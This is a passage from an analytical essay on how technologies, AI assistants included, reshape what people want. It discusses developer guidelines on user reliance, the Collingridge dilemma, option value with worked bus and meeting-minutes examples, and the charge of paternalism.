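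All of this depends on knowing E, and real assistants would have to rely on a substitute. The larger problem is that E stands for whatever conditions reward. If a woman's country turns against a minority, the gap between her tolerant values and the new norms widens, so the adaptive assistant gives her tolerance less weight just when the assistant might have helped her resist. Tomašev and colleagues admit that their model cannot distinguish helpful change from harmful change, and that attachment to past values may sometimes protect people, such as when human rights are being eroded. Their proposal gives assistants a way to follow a standard, but that standard comes from circumstances that technology has partly shaped.

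They also find a risk in letting developers supply it. When they add a pull towards one developer-written set of values, groups with distinct cultures become more alike, even if their members have little influence on one another.

### What developers have written

Developers have begun to publish such values. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-purpose models, though some specialised ones do not fully fit it. Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's request, her deeper goals, her unstated standards, her right to run her own life and her long-term flourishing. It does not want Claude to encourage excessive use or dependence, and accepts only the kind of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection".

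Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code. Claude can simply supply it if she has no wish to learn to write it herself, but the situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve her programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other support too. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, since people return to such a friend because the friendship does them good, not out of compulsion.

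By this standard Joan's assistant should write the birthday letter, since she endorses relying on it. The assistant can still influence her reflection. But Anthropic also appeals to what people have learned over time about being good for one another. It lists flattery, manipulation and isolating someone as harmful, and moralising as disrespectful. This standard is closer to a role norm, and chatbots did little to shape it. When the two standards conflict, Anthropic mostly leaves Claude to weigh them using its judgement, which the company accepts is less predictable and harder to evaluate than fixed rules.

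OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes a principle in the company's rules for its models headed "No other objectives". The model should work for the user's benefit, and not for OpenAI's revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. This rules out the crudest incentive to influence users, in which a system earns more by creating a habit. Someone still has to decide which time on the site benefits the user, and a user who has formed the habit may say that all of it does. OpenAI also combines a few hard rules with a larger set of defaults that other instructions can override. These defaults allow for people's differences, but they protect only those who leave them in place.

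There is some evidence on whether models comply, mostly from the companies. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced early results on its models' adherence. Later that year, the company began to treat emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a safety risk, and clinicians helped to define unhealthy attachment. By OpenAI's own count, replies that fell short of the standard it had set dropped by 65% to 80% after an update in October 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. These percentages don't show how common such replies were, since a fall of 80% could mean a drop from ten in 100 to two, or from ten in 10,000 to two.

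Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to its document. Sharma and colleagues' study of people who let Claude judge right and wrong used conversations from December 2025, the month before the document's date, so it did not test whether the new text works. Repeating the study with newer conversations would be a useful check. But even a model that follows its rules perfectly may change what people want. In the trial of AI companions, warmth increased people's wish for companionship from AI, and an assistant can be warm without breaking any rule. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to track what people want over time.

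### Too early to know, too late to change

Such research tends to arrive too late to be much use because of the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that came up with Google Glass. David Collingridge illustrated it with the car in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time congestion and pollution were obvious, people had moved to places they could reach only by car.

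Written rules can become entrenched too. The blogger thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution and discussion of it will spread through the text on which companies train future models. Nobody can cleanly filter this material out, so if Anthropic changes its mind, its later models and those of other companies will still be trained on the old version.

Changing wants make the dilemma worse, because the family with the robot may find that they now wash seven times as many sheets and not want to stop. A partial remedy is to write down in advance what would count as a bad result. For example, the parents could agree before the robot arrives to reconsider if the water bill doubles. The agreement shouldn't bind them, because they may have learned something by then, but it gives them a reason to reconsider that the robot didn't influence.

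Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can still change after they have spread, and preferring mistakes that show up early and are easy to correct. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. His advice suits people who don't know what they will want, because it doesn't require them to predict it.

### What an open option is worth

The economist David Kreps gave an exact account of why people might pay to keep options open in "A Representation Theorem for 'Preference for Flexibility'" (1979). He studied people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. If they always like a larger menu at least as much as a smaller one, and meet one further condition, they behave as if they were unsure of their own future tastes. In a simple version of his model, the value of a menu M is

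V(M) = Σ pₛ × (the best score that any option in M gets under taste s)

where pₛ is the probability of having taste s when the time comes to choose.

Take a town that is deciding whether to dismiss its bus drivers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that residents will come to prefer driverless buses and a 40% chance that they will prefer drivers. The scores are invented:

| What the town keeps | Score if residents prefer driverless | Score if residents prefer drivers | Expected score |
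|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless buses only | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Drivers only | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Both, with a choice later | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |

Keeping both options is worth 2.4 points more than the better of the other two choices. That difference is the option value, and the town should be willing to give up as much as that to keep enough drivers trained.

If keeping both options cost nothing, nobody would need a standard of good preference change to recommend it, because residents with either taste would do at least as well with the larger menu. If it does cost something, the town has to weigh one possible taste against another and assume that a point means the same under both tastes.

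The loop also affects the probabilities, so technology can make an alternative look not worth keeping by reducing the chance that anyone will want it. Suppose a company lends the town some driverless buses, and the trial raises to 90% the chance that residents will prefer them. Driverless buses alone now score 9.2 and both options together score 9.8, so the option value falls to 0.6. If keeping drivers trained takes one point off the score, it would have been worth doing before the trial but not after.

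More options are not always better, either. The man who wanted five minutes on social media did better with an app that cut him off, and most of the people who were offered limits on their phone use kept them. Someone who fears temptation may reasonably pay to have fewer options. She can still keep her options open in the longer term, for example with a limit that she can lift only after a day's notice.

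### Trials, skills and alternatives

A trial period can help people learn about a tool while it is still easy to give up, but they are usually asked to judge it at the end, after months of getting used to it. An office testing a program for meeting minutes could instead split its planners in half. One half would use the program during the first six months and the other half during the next six. The office would ask everyone at the end of each period whether to keep it.

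Suppose 80% of the current users say yes each time, but only 50% of the others do. The planners then favour the program more when they have it than when they don't, so a single vote at the end of an ordinary trial would have been misleading. If 80% of those who used it first still say yes after six months without it, their approval doesn't depend on having it. The comparison shows how much the verdict depends on when the office asks, but not whether 80% or 50% is the better verdict. The office should also let the contract lapse unless somebody decides to renew it, because otherwise the program stays by default.

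A trial is reversible only if people can still do without the tool. Suppose a planner needs ten minutes to check a program's draft of meeting minutes and 50 to write them by hand. If she writes up one meeting in five herself, she spends an average of eight extra minutes per meeting. That is a modest amount of time for staying able to spot the program's mistakes and having something to compare its work with. The US Naval Academy made a similar decision in 2015, when it brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation, which was a reason to teach them whether or not cadets enjoyed them.

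One person often can't keep an alternative available, just as one housewife couldn't keep the grocer delivering. Somebody has to pay to preserve a service that few people use, as when a council keeps some drivers or a bank keeps its counters open. No institution can preserve everything, and some old ways, such as carrying coal, are missed by few people. A practical rule is to protect what would be slow or expensive to rebuild. A family can change its robot's bed-making schedule in a minute, but a town might need years to recruit and train drivers again. Institutions can estimate how long rebuilding would take without judging whether anyone's tastes have improved.

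### The cost of waiting and the charge of paternalism

All these precautions can delay something useful. A man who can't dress himself would benefit from a household robot now, and if he is put in the comparison group of a year-long trial, he goes without that help for a year. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own product when it writes that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'". Delay also affects what people want, because the tools they already have keep shaping their preferences while they wait.

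A rough rule is that a year's delay is worth it if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the year reveals a mistake the town would otherwise be stuck with, L is the loss from being stuck, and c is the benefit it gives up by waiting. If the buses would bring benefits of $1 million a year and being stuck would cost $5 million, waiting is worthwhile only if p is above 20%. The formula can't escape the subject of this inquiry, because somebody has to value L and c, and may value them differently after a year on the buses. But it shows why reversibility is usually a better policy than delay. If the town can keep L small by retaining some drivers, it can start at once. The same reasoning favours giving robots first to people who need help dressing, and leaving the slower trials to families who want their sheets changed.

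The charge of paternalism is that designers should not decide how adults may change. This objection is strongest against rules that override what a person wants for the sake of a better self that someone else has imagined, and much weaker against limits on a company's own conduct. Forbidding an app to hide how it makes money, or requiring it to let people leave easily, does not restrict the user. Kanwal and Tran add that no design is neutral, because something has to appear at the top of the screen and whoever puts it there influences people, intentionally or not. They also point out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately, and that many people approve of this.

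This reply shows that designers can't avoid influencing people, but it doesn't entitle them to do so for whatever ends they think best. Consent is a better justification. Someone who sets a limit on her phone, or asks a tutor to withhold the answers, has chosen the restriction herself. An employer can require planners to write some minutes by hand because it needs people who can check the program, much as an airline can require pilots to practise. Nobody has comparable authority over Joan. Her assistant can mention that she once enjoyed writing to her sister and offer to help her start a letter of her own, but it should write the letter for her if she declines.
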